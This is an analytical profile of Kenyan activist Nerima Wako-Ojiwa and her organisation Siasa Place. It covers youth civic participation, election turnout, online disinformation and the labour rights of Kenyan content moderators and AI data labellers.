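# Nerima Wako-Ojiwa: Kenyan civic activist and executive director of Siasa Place

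## Education, early career and the founding of Siasa Place

Nerima Wako-Ojiwa is a Kenyan political analyst and the executive director of Siasa Place ("siasa" is Swahili for politics), a Nairobi organisation that has worked since 2015 to bring young people into politics. She is a familiar commentator on public affairs in Kenya, where she was known for years as Nerima Wako. Readers abroad are more likely to know her from November 2024, when she criticised American technology companies on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* for how they and their contractors treat the Kenyans who do the manual work behind AI.

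Much of that work is data annotation, also called data labelling, in which workers label images, text or video by hand so that an AI system can learn from them. Another large part is content moderation, in which workers review posts, images and videos and remove those that break a platform's rules. The workers are often employed by an outsourcing firm, which hires people to do another company's tasks, rather than by the technology company itself.

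Wako-Ojiwa came to this subject late, through the broader subject of young people's place in Kenyan public life. Most Kenyans are under 35, and most of those who work do so informally, without a contract or a regular wage. The 2010 constitution promises them a say in public decisions, which Kenyans call public participation. It also set up 47 county governments with their own budgets. Each county is divided into wards, and each ward elects a representative. Siasa Place's *About Us* cites the promise of participation as the organisation's inspiration. In *Talking Politics*, an interview from about 2019, Wako-Ojiwa complained to Agweyu that nobody prepares people to participate: "where's the constitution taught? It's not taught in school."

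### Alabama, Washington and the return to Nairobi

Born in Nairobi around 1989, Wako-Ojiwa finished school at the city's Aga Khan Academy and went straight to Jacksonville State University in Alabama on a scholarship. She was already familiar with politics through her family. Her grandfather had been a cabinet minister, and Gichana (2018) notes in *Celebrating Women* that her uncle Amos Wako was Kenya's attorney general and later a senator.

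She began in the sciences and earned top marks, but decided midway through her third year to switch to journalism, and added sociology as a second major. Siasa Place's *The Team* lists her bachelor's degree as 2010 and her master's in public administration as 2012. A full scholarship paid for the master's, which she told Agweyu was the course closest to her interests. She was also president of the International Student Organisation, which she recalled as her first experience of political office in *Youth should be an advantage, not a limitation*, an August 2017 interview in Nation.

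Wako-Ojiwa wrote in her scholarship application that she would return to Kenya, at that point intending to work as a journalist. By her own account, her time in Alabama changed what she wanted to do there. Her university had only four Kenyan students, and people there kept asking them about Kenya and Africa. She told Ronoh-Waweru (2016), in *Nerima Wako Inspiring the youth to embrace politics*, that explaining the country made her more attached to it. By the end of her six years in the United States, she was preoccupied with a "disconnect between the youth and politics".

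Wako-Ojiwa first saw youth programmes from the inside as an intern in Washington with the peacebuilding group Search for Common Ground. The group worked in about 30 African countries, but not in Kenya, and she dealt mainly with Burundi and Congo. Colleagues were talking about a Kenyan office, and she moved home without a job in the hope that it would open. When it did, the group hired her in Nairobi, and she worked for it there for about two years.

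Siasa Place grew out of what she found missing there, which she has described in two slightly different ways. She told Nyange, in *Nerima Wako taking the leap for youth to take part in politics*, a profile for the Kenyan news site Citizen Digital, that her programme was meant for young people but that she "hardly engaged with youth-led groups". She told Agweyu that the work consisted of strengthening civil society groups, on matters such as access to land for marginalised communities, and never really touched on young people. The accounts differ on the programme's purpose, but in both the organisation spent its time with established groups and officials, and young people had no place of their own in it. She saw the same thing at other big organisations, which would tell her they had a youth programme, "but youth was never the core".

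### Who founded Siasa Place, and with what money

While Wako-Ojiwa was waiting for the Nairobi office to open, a person she met at a conference asked whether she had thought of starting a place where young people could simply discuss politics. She took it up as a challenge, and for the next two years she worked at the office from seven in the morning until three, then at Siasa Place until late evening, sometimes midnight.

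Accounts of the founding differ. Nyange wrote that Wako-Ojiwa founded the organisation in 2015. The Obama Foundation's *Scheffer Okore*, an entry on a participant in its African leadership programme, describes Scheaffer Okore, an international relations graduate of the University of Nairobi, as "co-founder and program manager". Wako-Ojiwa's own early interviews support the second account better. In August 2016, about a year after the founding, she told Ronoh-Waweru that she had set it up "together with a group of friends". In Nation's *Politics runs in my blood*, from September 2017, she introduced herself as "one of the founding members". Neither interview names the others or refers to a registration document, which would be better evidence. Still, her own statements from soon after the founding make it fairly safe to call her a co-founder, along with Okore, who is no longer on the staff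 list.

Accounts of the founding date also differ slightly. In August 2017 she told the Nation that the group had started three years earlier, which would mean 2014. A month later she told the same newspaper that it had started in 2015, the year Siasa Place and its funders also give. The friends may well have been meeting before the organisation formally existed.

Siasa Place had no outside money for its first year, and Wako-Ojiwa lived on consultancy work. "Youth are not really trusted," she said of donors in the August 2017 interview, so the group worked to earn their trust by being punctual, organised and consistent. The first donor's cheque, which she photographed, was for 250,000 Kenyan shillings, roughly 2,500 US dollars at mid-2010s rates. Most of it went on the event it was meant to fund, where each volunteer received 2,000 shillings for transport.

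Wako-Ojiwa told Agweyu that people assumed a senior politician was funding the organisation, and that the absence of one worried them more. In the same interview she said, without offering evidence, that her phone was tapped and that people followed her.

Later funding is easier to trace. The Hewlett Foundation, a Californian charity, lists a grant of $300,000 over 24 months in its record *Siasa Place* (2022). The money was for WriteAfrica, a platform where young people publish articles, cartoons and short videos about how they live and how officials govern them. The foundation's *Siasa Place* (2024) lists a second grant of $300,000 over 24 months, awarded on 25 September 2024. This grant was for general operating support, which an organisation can spend on salaries, rent or other needs, and which small groups find much harder to get than project money. Its term ended in September 2026.

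### From training to petition to result

In its first two years, Siasa Place mainly held discussions. By September 2017 it had held up to 20 community dialogues and about 100 Twitter discussions, and had announced a plan to train 47 young writers, one from each county, to follow that year's election campaign. It continues the online discussions in a weekly chat called #SiasaWednesday. In the counties, it holds open meetings called SiasaTalks, where staff take an everyday problem and show which public body is responsible for it. A separate programme, Women at Web, encourages women to stay in online political discussion despite abuse, and by about 2019 it also covered Tanzania, Uganda and Rwanda.

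When the Senate was considering a bill on public participation, Siasa Place recommended that the government announce consultations on websites and social media as well as in the official gazette, and perhaps build an app. Wako-Ojiwa told Agweyu that the officials laughed. About a year later, a member of parliament invited young people to design such an app. She took this as a sign that the recommendation had influenced officials, which is possible, but the idea was not unusual by then.

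Siasa Place says young people take little part in county government because counties lack a policy for public participation, a budget for it and staff who know how to run it, and because young people don't know that the opportunities exist. It therefore trains both officials and young people. In Busia County, on the Ugandan border, a project in 2018 and 2019 taught 350 young people, 50 from each of seven sub-counties, about elected leaders' duties to them and how the county draws up its budget and development plans. The trainees formed a steering committee that continued organising after the project ended. The Imara Leadership programme trained 24 young people alongside 120 administrators and led to ward meetings in Kisumu where none had been held before.

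By its own count, Siasa Place has strengthened more than ten youth organisations in the counties and trained over 60 ward committee members in advocacy, budget tracking and drafting petitions. The trainees submitted 15 petitions. Among the results, the organisation lists the start of rubbish collection in Homa Bay, the renovation of school toilets in Kakamega, and repairs to sewage and health facilities in Busia and Kericho.

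It does not match petitions to results, so a reader cannot tell how many of the 15 succeeded or how long any took. It is also unclear which improvements the authorities had already planned. Kunyobo gave a little more detail on one case in *State of service provision in Idakho North Ward, Kakamega County*, describing a follow-up baraza, or public meeting, in the community of Mumbetsa, where residents credited Siasa Place's advocacy with a new toilet block at the primary school. WritAfrica, the site that grew out of the WriteAfrica grant, lists the article beside pieces on the Finance Bill of 2024, which suggests it dates from around the middle of that year.

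Siasa Place runs that site, so Kunyobo's article is not independent, but most of it consists of complaints. Local clinics stopped seeing patients as early as two in the afternoon, one dispensary had a single nurse, and late county bursaries had forced students to postpone examinations. Residents did not know who their ward administrator was or when public participation took place. That last complaint is awkward for Siasa Place, whose main work is telling people such things, so its publication there makes the credit for the toilets easier to believe.

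A more recent case shows the stages in between. According to Maina's *Where the state fails, the Community steps in*, local groups met again after a baraza on 16 February 2026 for residents of Kiplombe Ward in Uasin Gishu County, and elected a chairman, a secretary and a treasurer to speak with one voice. At another meeting on 15 May, held at the local chief's office, residents discovered that the building had no toilet. In *Lack of Toilet Facility at Kiplombe Chief's Office Raises Concern Among Residents*, Maina describes raising the matter with the chief, who confirmed it with some embarrassment, and then with the ward administrator, who replied that plans were under way and that the money had reportedly been released. The toilet had not yet been built when the article was written.

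Many meetings produce less concrete results. Wanjiru's *Community Baraza Held by Siasa Place Organization at Kakamega, Kaburengu* reports that young people there raised unemployment, crime and hospitals without medicine, and that the event closed with a call for continued engagement. This pattern makes sense, because a ward or a school can build a toilet within a budget year and a petition can name the person who should do it, but no county official can solve unemployment in the same way.

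Wako-Ojiwa also claims one victory at national level. In October 2019 the government appointed Mary Wambui, a former member of parliament, to chair the National Employment Authority, and many Kenyans objected that she was out of touch with unemployed graduates. Wako-Ojiwa told Nyange that Siasa Place led the protest, and said, "We took the matter to court, and we won." Justice Onesmas Makau did quash the appointment on 17 January 2020, as The Star reported in *Mary Wambui's appointment to state job was irregular, court rules* (2020), but Siasa Place's part in the case is less certain. Nation's *Court quashes Mary Wambui appointment to Employment Authority* credits a suit by the Kenya Young Parliamentarians Association with the earlier order that kept Wambui out of the post. Siasa Place may have joined that suit or brought one alongside it, but for now Wako-Ojiwa is the only source for its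 involvement.

### The reach figures

Most short biographies of Wako-Ojiwa give the same figures for Siasa Place: over 8,000 young people directly engaged, work in 13 counties, and 180 online campaigns with 131 million impressions. These figures appear on the current staff page and in an older version, Siasa Place's *Nerima Wako-Ojiwa*, which was online by May 2024. The Platform Cooperativism Consortium, a network that promotes worker-owned online businesses, repeats them. Tech Policy Press' *Nerima Wako* gives all but the number of counties, alongside a project under way "right after the Kenya general election", apparently the one in August 2022. The figures are therefore probably about four years old and exclude later work, including the Kiplombe meetings.

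The largest figure, 131 million impressions, is the least informative. An impression is one display of a post on one screen, so a person who scrolls past the same post five times without reading it adds five to the total. The figure cannot be a count of people, since Kenya has only a little over 50 million inhabitants. It averages about 730,000 displays for each of the 180 campaigns, which is respectable for a small organisation but does not measure what anyone learned. The 8,000 figure does count people, an average of around 600 for each of the 13 counties.

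A newer figure has a similar problem. Siasa Place reports digital campaigns "reaching over 850,000", but it gets that total by adding 220,000 people reached by a campaign on injustices in education to 631,000 views and engagements on other material. These are different units, and the same person can be counted in both.

### Fellowship and board posts

In 2018 Wako-Ojiwa joined the Obama Foundation's Leaders programme for Africa, which brings together people in their twenties and thirties who run civic projects or hold office. The foundation's entry for her is titled *Martha Wako*. She told Nyange that the contacts had led to opportunities for her, and that the young politicians she met there faced problems much like those in Kenya.

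Wako-Ojiwa is vice-chair of the youth coordinating committee of the Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission (IEBC), which registers voters and runs elections in Kenya. She had earlier told the Nation, after the 2017 election, that the commission's voter education was thorough but had reached only about 4.5 million of a possible 8 million young people. She also convenes Youth Serving Organizations Kenya, a consortium of 22 youth groups. Siasa Place's staff page listed both roles by May 2024 but gives no starting year for either. The Kenya Human Rights Commission's undated *Nerima Wako-Ojiwa* lists her as a board member representing young people. That commission is a non-governmental organisation, separate from the state's human rights body.

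## Political analysis and commentary in the media

Wako-Ojiwa became a political analyst around the time she set up Siasa Place. She told Nation in September 2017 that she had decided three years earlier to be "intentional about analysing politics", and by then interviewers were asking about her confidence on television. She has also appeared on radio and written a column for The East African, a Nairobi weekly that covers the region. The column was running in 2018 and 2019, and the Platform Cooperativism Consortium now lists her as a former columnist.

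Wako-Ojiwa comments mostly on domestic subjects, including corruption, health care, elections and the place of women. In Nyamweya's undated interview *Kenyans want a government that talks less and works more*, Wako-Ojiwa discusses why Kenyans should look again at the 2010 constitution, which she described to Agweyu as "so progressive". She often asks what a political argument leaves out. When three judges proposed lowering the age of consent to 16, men in her office defended the idea, arguing that girls sometimes lie about their age. She told Agweyu that the men should have asked how a girl without an identity card had got into a club and bought alcohol.

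Many Kenyans say that analysts only give opinions, and Wako-Ojiwa partly agrees. "Yes they are opinions, but they are politically-based opinions," she told Gichana in 2018. She said that people understand the same events differently, so it helps to hear several interpretations. This is a weak defence, since any party spokesman could offer it. She made a better one when she complained that Kenyan intellectuals join political sides and argue from clan and tribe, and said she wanted young people to speak on "facts, law and the constitution".

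The statistics Wako-Ojiwa cites in interviews are of mixed accuracy. She told Gichana that 2,077 of about 14,000 candidates in the 2017 elections were women, or 15 per cent, and the percentage matches those counts. But in a podcast interview with Hendrix (2025), *Technology, Labor Rights, and Political Power in Kenya and Across Africa*, she said that "Kenya is 68% unemployed", which cannot be right for the whole country. She probably meant young people, for whom some estimates are that high.

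Wako-Ojiwa told Agweyu that many politicians had offered her a lot to work with them, but that her faith kept her from accepting. She used to rule out running for office because she felt more objective outside it, but by about 2019 she was open to the idea. She also comments on elections while serving on the electoral commission's youth committee, which her audience should know.

In her column *Who'd be a woman politician?* (15 February 2019), Wako-Ojiwa argued that student politics is a replica of national politics. Candidates print hundreds of fliers, raise money, form voting blocs and make promises that they forget once in office. Some universities had banned clubs linked to a tribe because the clubs bred hate speech. She wrote that these habits start earlier, with primary school candidates no older than ten who promise extra snacks and hand out sweets for votes. Her main concern was that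 women rarely run for president at university, where the contest is "completely different" for them. A 2018 column on the cost of living had a headline advising readers to panic or find at least three jobs.

One explanation she had given Gichana for the shortage of women was that Kenya's leading men came up through KANU, the party that ruled from independence until 2002, and took pride in bringing in younger men and grooming their own sons. Women had no such line of succession, and she found "no sense of mentorship" among the older activists she respected. She also criticized women already in office, asking whether they were really pushing for the constitutional rule that no gender may hold more than two-thirds of elected seats.

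Her own appearances drew some of the hostility she described. After one late television discussion, people messaged her husband on Facebook to ask when he had eaten. On the morning of the Agweyu interview, one commenter called her a spoilt brat from a corrupt family, and another tagged a well-known, combative politician, apparently to get his followers to attack her. She told Gichana that women in politics may keep up to ten social media accounts, including one under a false name, usually a man's, for fighting back.

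### Young voters and the 2027 election

Wako-Ojiwa has most often discussed why young Kenyans stay away from elections. Just after the August 2017 election, she told Nation that many "still feel that their vote does not count". She was not sure what Siasa Place should tell first-time voters who wondered whether they had been right to vote.

Agweyu later asked her why people should bother voting if, as abstainers argued, the results are predetermined. Wako-Ojiwa did not really dispute the premise. She thought a small group already controlled politics at the top and Kenyans had "never really had that choice". But she said people worried too much about "the King" and too little about their ward, since the president would not push a policy through their county. She said some wards elected a man because he was a popular motorcycle-taxi rider, and that she had sat in policy meetings with representatives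 who could not read. Americans, she argued, could survive a terrible president because they had chosen their other representatives wisely and had laws to rely on. By June 2025 she was less confident of that, and told Hendrix that Elon Musk in the Oval Office was "the same thing" Kenyans had been seeing at home.

In a 2026 interview with the Kenyan station Radio Generation, Wako-Ojiwa said that millions of previously inactive voters may turn out in August 2027, but that distrust of the electoral system and the parties discourages many from voting. She had told Nation in 2017 that the parties were "fluid", with politicians hopping from one to another, and wondered whether they had any foundations.

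Civic education is of limited use if distrust is the main obstacle. A lesson on the constitution is more helpful to someone who does not know what a ward representative does than to someone who knows but expects the winner to change sides. Cynthia Njeri, a 26-year-old activist, expressed this distrust to IPS Journal in about 2025: "Elections just pick who will disappoint you more politely." The same commentary credits Wako-Ojiwa with observing that young Kenyans are leaving campaign rallies for digital mobilisation, and cautions that online movements often miss young people in rural areas.

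Figures from late 2025 gave little sign of a surge. The Star reported that December that people under 35 made up 57 per cent of eligible voters but only about 40 per cent of the 22.1 million on the register. Their share was also 40 per cent for the 2022 election, which *The silent vote* (Mulema, 2023) described as a decline of 5.17 per cent from 2017. By 5 December, the IEBC had registered 148,315 voters, about 2 per cent of the 6.8 million it hoped to add before the 2027 election.

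Turnout looked no better in the by-elections of 27 November, where one electoral commissioner, Francis Aduol, called young people's participation "pathetic". In *Low turnout recorded in Kariobangi North by-election*, Modachi (2025) reported that by the afternoon 118 of 671 registered voters had voted at one polling station in the Nairobi ward, and 128 of 609 at another. That is about one in five, in an election for the office Wako-Ojiwa most wants people to care about. These figures are weak evidence about young people, because by-elections draw few voters in most countries, polling had not closed, and the counts do not separate voters by age. Aduol based his remark partly on what he had seen in one constituency, where most voters were elderly women.

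Registration then picked up sharply. Capital FM's *Making politics ‘fun, trendy, sexy’* (2026), a reprinted BBC report, gives a figure of 2.6 million new voters by the end of a registration period earlier in 2026. Ademba Allans, a student journalist, had promoted registration online with selfies, music and jokes. Many of those Allans addressed belonged to the generation behind the 2024 protests, which forced the government to retreat on a tax bill and ended in a deadly police crackdown. On the protests' anniversary, 25 June, young people in Kisumu registered to vote instead of protesting, according to Capital FM's *Kisumu Youth Choose Voter Registration Over Protests During Gen Z Anniversary* (2026).

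Cost and distance probably explain the jump better than a sudden return of trust. Charles Munyui, a political commentator, had told The Star that registering could mean a 200-shilling trip to the constituency headquarters, too much for a student living hand to mouth, and that mass registration would give such people another chance. So some of the young people missing from the register in December may not have been apathetic or distrustful. The gap has not closed, however. Even if all 2.6 million newcomers were under 35, which is unlikely, young people would make up only about 46 per cent of the register.

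Some registered voters also stay at home. WYSU (2022), an American public radio station, reported low turnout on election day in 2022. Final turnout was about 65 per cent of registered voters, down from nearly 80 per cent in August 2017. The title of Nyambura's *Where are the Gen Zs?* suggests that a parliamentary by-election in Ol Kalou in July 2026 revived the complaint about absent young voters.

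Young voters do not agree on a candidate either. In June 2026 the pollster Infotrak surveyed 3,000 adults and found that Edwin Sifuna, the senator for Nairobi, was the most popular figure among those aged 18 to 26, with 20 per cent, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). President William Ruto led among all adults with 32 per cent. Allans regards the lack of allegiance as a strength and calls the group "more of a swing vote". In *Can youth break Kenya's politics-as-usual cycle?*, Ochiro names campaign costs, weak organisation and co-option by established politicians as the obstacles. The registration figures make Wako-Ojiwa's forecast of millions of new voters plausible, but a movement without a party or a candidate will find it harder to get them to the polls.

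### Meta's decision to end fact-checking

On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, would end its fact-checking programme. Under the programme, independent organisations reviewed posts and Meta labelled the false ones. Zuckerberg said that fact-checking had become a tool of censorship and that the company's filters were removing legitimate discussion. A Meta executive said that fact-checkers outside the United States would stay for now.

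In *Meta Discards Fact-Checking* (2025), Wako-Ojiwa and Liz Orembo, a research fellow at the think tank Research ICT Africa, discussed Meta's decision to drop fact-checking. They thought it owed as much to politics as to free expression, because Donald Trump and other leaders had been demanding lighter moderation.

Meta's replacement was modelled on Community Notes, the system on X in which users write and rate corrections to other people's posts. Orembo and Wako argue that such a system favours whoever is best organised. The Kenyan government already employs bloggers to steer discussion and counter calls for accountability, and people who can manufacture a trend can also flood a rating system. Ordinary users have less time and money, and correcting the powerful may put them at risk. More than 80 Kenyans were reportedly abducted between June and December 2024 after challenging the ruling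 elite on social media.

They do not discuss the system's main safeguard. X shows a note publicly only if users who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful, so a single bloc cannot easily push through a false correction. The safeguard is much weaker against a bloc trying to suppress a true correction, since it only has to vote the note down. State-paid bloggers would mostly want to suppress true corrections, so the objection still applies, but more narrowly.

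As an example of online speech leading to bloodshed, they write that a government official's Facebook post in Sudan in 2016 directly triggered violence that killed over 200 people. They appear to have confused Sudan with South Sudan. The details match the fighting that broke out in South Sudan's capital, Juba, in July 2016 after the vice-president's spokesman posted a false report that the vice-president had been arrested. The case shows that a post can set off killing, but it is weaker evidence that fact-checking could prevent it, because rival armed forces were already facing each other in the city and a reviewer would have had minutes to act.

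Meta began testing its own notes in the United States in March 2025 and ended its fact-checking programme there in April, but at that stage it kept the programme in other countries. Orembo and Wako's fears for Africa would therefore be realised only if the company took a further step.

They also argue more broadly that technology companies are "colluding with African leaders" and that both sides benefit. Ruto promotes digital work as a source of jobs for the young. Meg Whitman, then the American ambassador and a former head of eBay, helped arrange his state visit to the United States and meetings with technology companies there. He later spoke in favour of a bill to shield such companies from lawsuits. Their other example is Worldcoin, Sam Altman's project to scan people's eyes in return for cryptocurrency, which they say escaped penalties for privacy violations in Kenya after a meeting with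 Ruto.

All this is good evidence of access and common interests, but not of a bargain. In Worldcoin's case, they infer the cause from the order of events. The project also did not escape permanently, because Kenya's High Court ordered it in May 2025 to delete the biometric data it had collected from Kenyans.

### State propaganda and restrictions online

Wako-Ojiwa returned to the subject in June 2025, when Hendrix interviewed her together with Odanga Madung, a Kenyan journalist who researches technology and politics. She said that Kenyans follow politicians the way other people follow film stars, and that one insult from an account with millions of followers can start a serious dispute. Young people's slang can change meaning within months, so she doubted that software could moderate it without people.

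Wako-Ojiwa said that the state pays for bots and bloggers to drown out people who share accurate information. Madung, whose earlier research exposed a trade in paid political hashtags on Kenyan Twitter, made a similar claim. This is the best supported of her claims, although neither said who made the payments or how much they were.

Wako-Ojiwa said that much disinformation comes from government agencies, "especially now when they're utilizing artificial intelligence". She said the foreign ministry had "done that twice", meaning that the ministry itself had spread AI-made falsehoods, and that members of the public then pointed out that the material was AI-generated. She did not describe or date the two posts.

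She also described a quieter form of censorship, in which particular people's feeds stop refreshing while everyone else's work normally. Those affected ask one another in group chats whether something has slowed down. She reported having problems herself on X Spaces, the platform's live audio discussions: "I'm kicked out almost immediately, I can't hear, I can't unmute my mic."

There is little reason to doubt that this happened to her. The cause is much less clear, since the host of a discussion can remove a listener and the app can fail. A Kenyan network operator could slow one customer's connection, but X encrypts its traffic, so removing one account from one discussion would require access to the platform or the account. Measuring several critics' connections alongside those of ordinary users nearby could test the claim about slow feeds.

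The evidence for physical intimidation is stronger. Madung had interviewed Billy Mwangi and other men about their abduction in December 2024, and he attributed it to their satirical AI-generated images of Ruto. He also warned that governments use the platforms' real failures, such as children's exposure to pornography, to justify controls on political speech, and he cited a Kenyan communications bill then under discussion as an example.

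This is a problem for Wako-Ojiwa, who wants somebody held accountable for disinformation but regards the government as one of its main sources. In their article, she and Orembo proposed that platforms work with groups in each country so that none has too much power. They did not say who would choose the groups, or what would happen if the government insisted on being one.

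## How Siasa Place took up the rights of digital workers

The Kenyan government, which Wako-Ojiwa accuses of paying bloggers, also urges young people to look for work online. Kenyans call this campaign Taptengelei, variously spelt, after a village where President Ruto promised young people computers so that they could work for organisations abroad and earn dollars. The nickname came from a humorous video about his visit.

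Siasa Place works mainly with people between 18 and 35, the age group the campaign addresses. Wako-Ojiwa told Hendrix in June 2025 that the moderators, annotators and Uber and Bolt drivers it supports tend to be young, and that they look for work online because there is so little other work. Her account fits a newer estimate by the research company Ipsos that the economy added 782,300 jobs in 2024, most of them informal, for a labour force of about 23 million (reported in Etyang 2026, *Kenya gig economy grows as youth turn to digital jobs*). Newsline's *Siasa Place launched a study Taptangelei advocating for youth employment* reports that Wako-Ojiwa also said the government talked up online work partly because it could not show that it had created jobs.

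### The moderators' dispute of 2023

Siasa Place had taken up the rights of digital workers by the first week of May 2023. Around 1 May, more than 150 content moderators who had worked on Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and ChatGPT met at a Nairobi hotel and resolved to form a union, according to Foxglove, a British legal campaign group, in *Looking back at the Nairobi content moderation summit* (2023). NTV Kenya's undated report on the decision, *Kenya-based Facebook, TikTok, ChatGPT content moderators resolve to form union*, cites Wako-Ojiwa.

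The earliest firm date for Siasa Place's involvement with digital workers is 6 May 2023, when dismissed Facebook moderators posted a petition update that ended with thanks to their lawyer, Foxglove and Siasa Place (Mugisha, 2023, *Peaceful sit-in to ask for April salary and obedience to court orders*). The day before, they had held a sit-in at Sama, the outsourcing firm that had employed them, to ask for their April salaries. The thanks suggest that Siasa Place had been helping for some time, perhaps since March, when the moderators were already in court.

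According to Machoni's *Silent Heroes*, an undated article on Siasa Place's own publishing site, the organization became interested because of the moderators' complaints about unexplained deductions from their pay. Siasa Place accused Sama of failing to pass statutory deductions on to the revenue authority, and asked the authority and journalists to investigate. Machoni reports that Sama denied underpaying staff or obstructing a union, but does not provide documents supporting the tax accusation or include the company's response to it.

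By the end of the year Njenga Kimani, a researcher at Siasa Place, had the job of identifying the problems that content moderators faced and planning campaigns about them. Hendrix (2023) interviewed him together with three former moderators for *Checking on the Progress of Content Moderators in Africa*. Kimani wanted Kenya to recognise moderation as a profession, like law, medicine or teaching. He also wanted moderators to unionise and Parliament to legislate.

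The comparison with doctors and lawyers is loose, because those professions owe much of their standing to control over who may practise, while an outsourcing firm can hire a newcomer with no licence. But this is a good argument for Kimani's other proposal, a union, since workers who are easy to replace individually have more to gain from one.

### From moderators to all digital workers

Siasa Place widened its work in March 2024, after Remotasks, a website that paid people by the task to label data, reportedly closed to Kenyans. Many unemployed young people had depended on the site. The Star's *Why civil society wants list of compliant foreign digital companies published* (2024) reported that Siasa Place and three other groups demanded action on 16 March. One of the other groups was the Kenya Human Rights Commission, which lists Wako-Ojiwa as a board member.

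In a joint statement, published as the Kenya Human Rights Commission's *Taptengelei*, the groups objected that the government was promoting "ALL and ANY digital jobs" without protecting the people who did them. They also criticised Ruto for visiting Sama with Ethiopia's prime minister on 27 February while workers were suing the company. The groups wanted Parliament's labour committee to investigate foreign digital companies. They also wanted the Export Processing Zones Authority, which oversees firms in Kenya's export zones, to audit those companies and publish the results. Such an audit suits a company like Sama, which is registered in an export zone and has an office to inspect, but would be harder to apply to a website that can close a worker's account from abroad.

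The statement, citing the 2019 census, put youth unemployment at about 39 per cent, well below the 68 per cent that Wako-Ojiwa gave Hendrix a year later.

By then the labour work was called Project ETHER, short for Ethical Tech Ecosystem for Human Rights. The Ford Foundation, a large American charity, supports it. According to Siasa Place's *Politics, Tech, and Rights*, the project aims to make the labour market in Kenya's technology industries safe and respectful of human rights. As part of this, Siasa Place campaigns for digital labour to be recognised as work and for digital workers to get the benefits that other workers have.

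### The 2024 study

Just before Labour Day 2024, Siasa Place published what it called a rapid study of what young people in Nairobi, Mombasa, Kisumu and Nakuru thought of digital work. According to Wako-Ojiwa's summary, 92 per cent agreed that digitalisation had created more work opportunities, but only 39 per cent had explored digital jobs themselves. Fifty-four per cent approved of state training schemes such as Ajira and Jitume, while 15 per cent thought there was enough information about digital jobs.

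Respondents also distinguished work, which meant short-term income, from employment, which was regular and had a predictable wage. Most saw online jobs as work, something part-time or a "landing space" until a real job came along. They worried about companies closing abruptly or ending contracts without following procedure.

According to The Kenya Times' *Report Reveals How Gen Z Reacted to Ruto's Finya Computer Jobs*, the most common complaint, from 25.5 per cent, was that online jobs offered very limited opportunities, and 22 per cent complained about training and preparation. The newspaper also quotes interviewees aged 25 to 34. Faith, a 28-year-old from the Nairobi settlement of Kibera, pointed out that online work requires electricity and internet bundles. Others mentioned taxes on gig work and "gatekeepers" who decide who gets in.

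Of the respondents, 15 per cent thought there was enough information and, according to The Kenya Times, 16 per cent complained of a lack of it, so most apparently said neither. That would make sense if Siasa Place asked people what they liked and disliked and then counted the answers. The 54 per cent would then be those who mentioned training as something they liked, and the other 46 per cent did not necessarily disapprove of it. In her summary, Wako-Ojiwa also reports that 29 per cent said that digital jobs do not solve unemployment and that information is inadequate. The newspaper lists these as separate complaints, with 14 and 16 per cent, so she seems to have added them together.

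Neither account gives the number of respondents or explains how Siasa Place chose them. Even a random sample of 100 people would have a margin of error of about ten points either way on the 54 per cent figure, so the true share could be below half. The gap between 92 and 39 per cent is too wide for sample size alone to explain, but young people recruited through Siasa Place's own contacts could still differ from others. The study also left out rural youth. Most respondents had never looked into digital jobs, so the study is better evidence of the work's reputation than of its conditions.

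For a later, more solid study, Siasa Place and two partners, the Friedrich Naumann Foundation and Fuatilia Ahadi, interviewed 481 people about Ajira training centres in Homa Bay, Kakamega and Mombasa counties. The Standard's *The disconnect between Ajira Digital Program and job market* reports that five of 12 centres in Kakamega did not exist. One centre had three working laptops out of 30, and another had two out of 39. Members of parliament or their associates controlled some centres, and others were in police stations and chiefs' offices, which young people found intimidating.

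As of August 2024, 37 per cent of the programme's graduates were unemployed and about 35 per cent were self-employed. Without a comparison group, these figures cannot show whether the training helped. The missing centres are stronger evidence, because anyone can check whether a centre exists. Their absence also suggests that some of the approval in the earlier study was for the idea of state training rather than what the state provided.

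### What the recommendations would change

Wako-Ojiwa drew nine recommendations from the rapid study. Several concern training, such as helping people after a course ends and designing programmes that survive a change of government. The most important for workers' rights are to recognise digital work as employment, judge jobs by quality as well as number, and set and enforce conditions for outsourcing firms and big technology companies that enter Kenya.

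Their effect on a moderator with a three-month contract would vary a lot. Fairwork, a research project that rates working conditions at digital companies, explains in *In Memory of Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi* that outsourcing firms often tie such contracts to one client's project. The worker may therefore have to leave when the client ends the project.

Recognising digital labour as employment would most help people paid by the task. Siasa Place's *Why Digital Labour Must Be Recognised as Real Work* lists what they should gain: a minimum wage, health insurance, pension contributions and the right to unionise. Moderators already have employment contracts, but these run out. After the sit-in of May 2023, Sama said that each moderator's employment had "expired automatically" on the contract's end date, though the moderators' lawyer argued that a court order barred the companies from ending the contracts.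 To help moderators, a law would have to limit repeated short contracts or treat them as continuous service, but Wako-Ojiwa's summary proposes neither.

Judging jobs by quality would change what the government can claim to have achieved. In a simple headcount, one position held by four people for three months each can count as four jobs. Siasa Place wants every job to meet a minimum standard of fair pay, security and room to grow, but the summary does not set a wage or a length of contract. The moderator would benefit only if the government attached an incentive to the standard, such as tax relief or access to state-trained recruits.

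Entry conditions would help moderators most directly, since the government could require honest job descriptions, proper psychological care or a minimum contract before a firm opened. James Oyange Odhiambo, a former TikTok moderator, told Hendrix in 2023 that his contract was for a customer service representative. He learned what the job really was only during the interview and training.

The obvious objection is that companies can go elsewhere. The Standard's *Ruto's push to protect Big Tech sparks constitutional showdown* reports that Ruto said Sama planned to move to Uganda because of its legal troubles in Kenya, and that he promised to protect outsourcing firms from lawsuits. Secrecy is another obstacle, because people outside the negotiations can't enforce a condition without knowing whether it exists. *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) counted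 at least 12 publicly documented engagements between Kenya and global technology companies since 2023, but found that the agreements and oversight behind many of them were largely hidden from the public.

### Training, lobbying and a death in Nairobi

Angela Chukunzira, one of the three journalists, had earlier been a researcher on Project ETHER. Her conference paper for the project, *Digital chains, mental strains*, used interviews with Nairobi moderators and AI data labellers to examine how the work affected their mental health.

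Most of the project's other activities resemble Siasa Place's civic programmes. The organisation teaches workers their rights, holds town halls and writes policy briefs, and it says it has met policymakers in Nairobi, Mombasa and Kisumu about recognising platform work in law. In *Building a Fair Gig Economy Starts with Youth*, Siasa Place claims that 200 riders in Nakuru formed a digital co-operative after one of its workshops and now negotiate better rates, but it does not name the co-operative or give the rates. Delivery apps usually set their own prices, so it is unclear whom the riders negotiate with.

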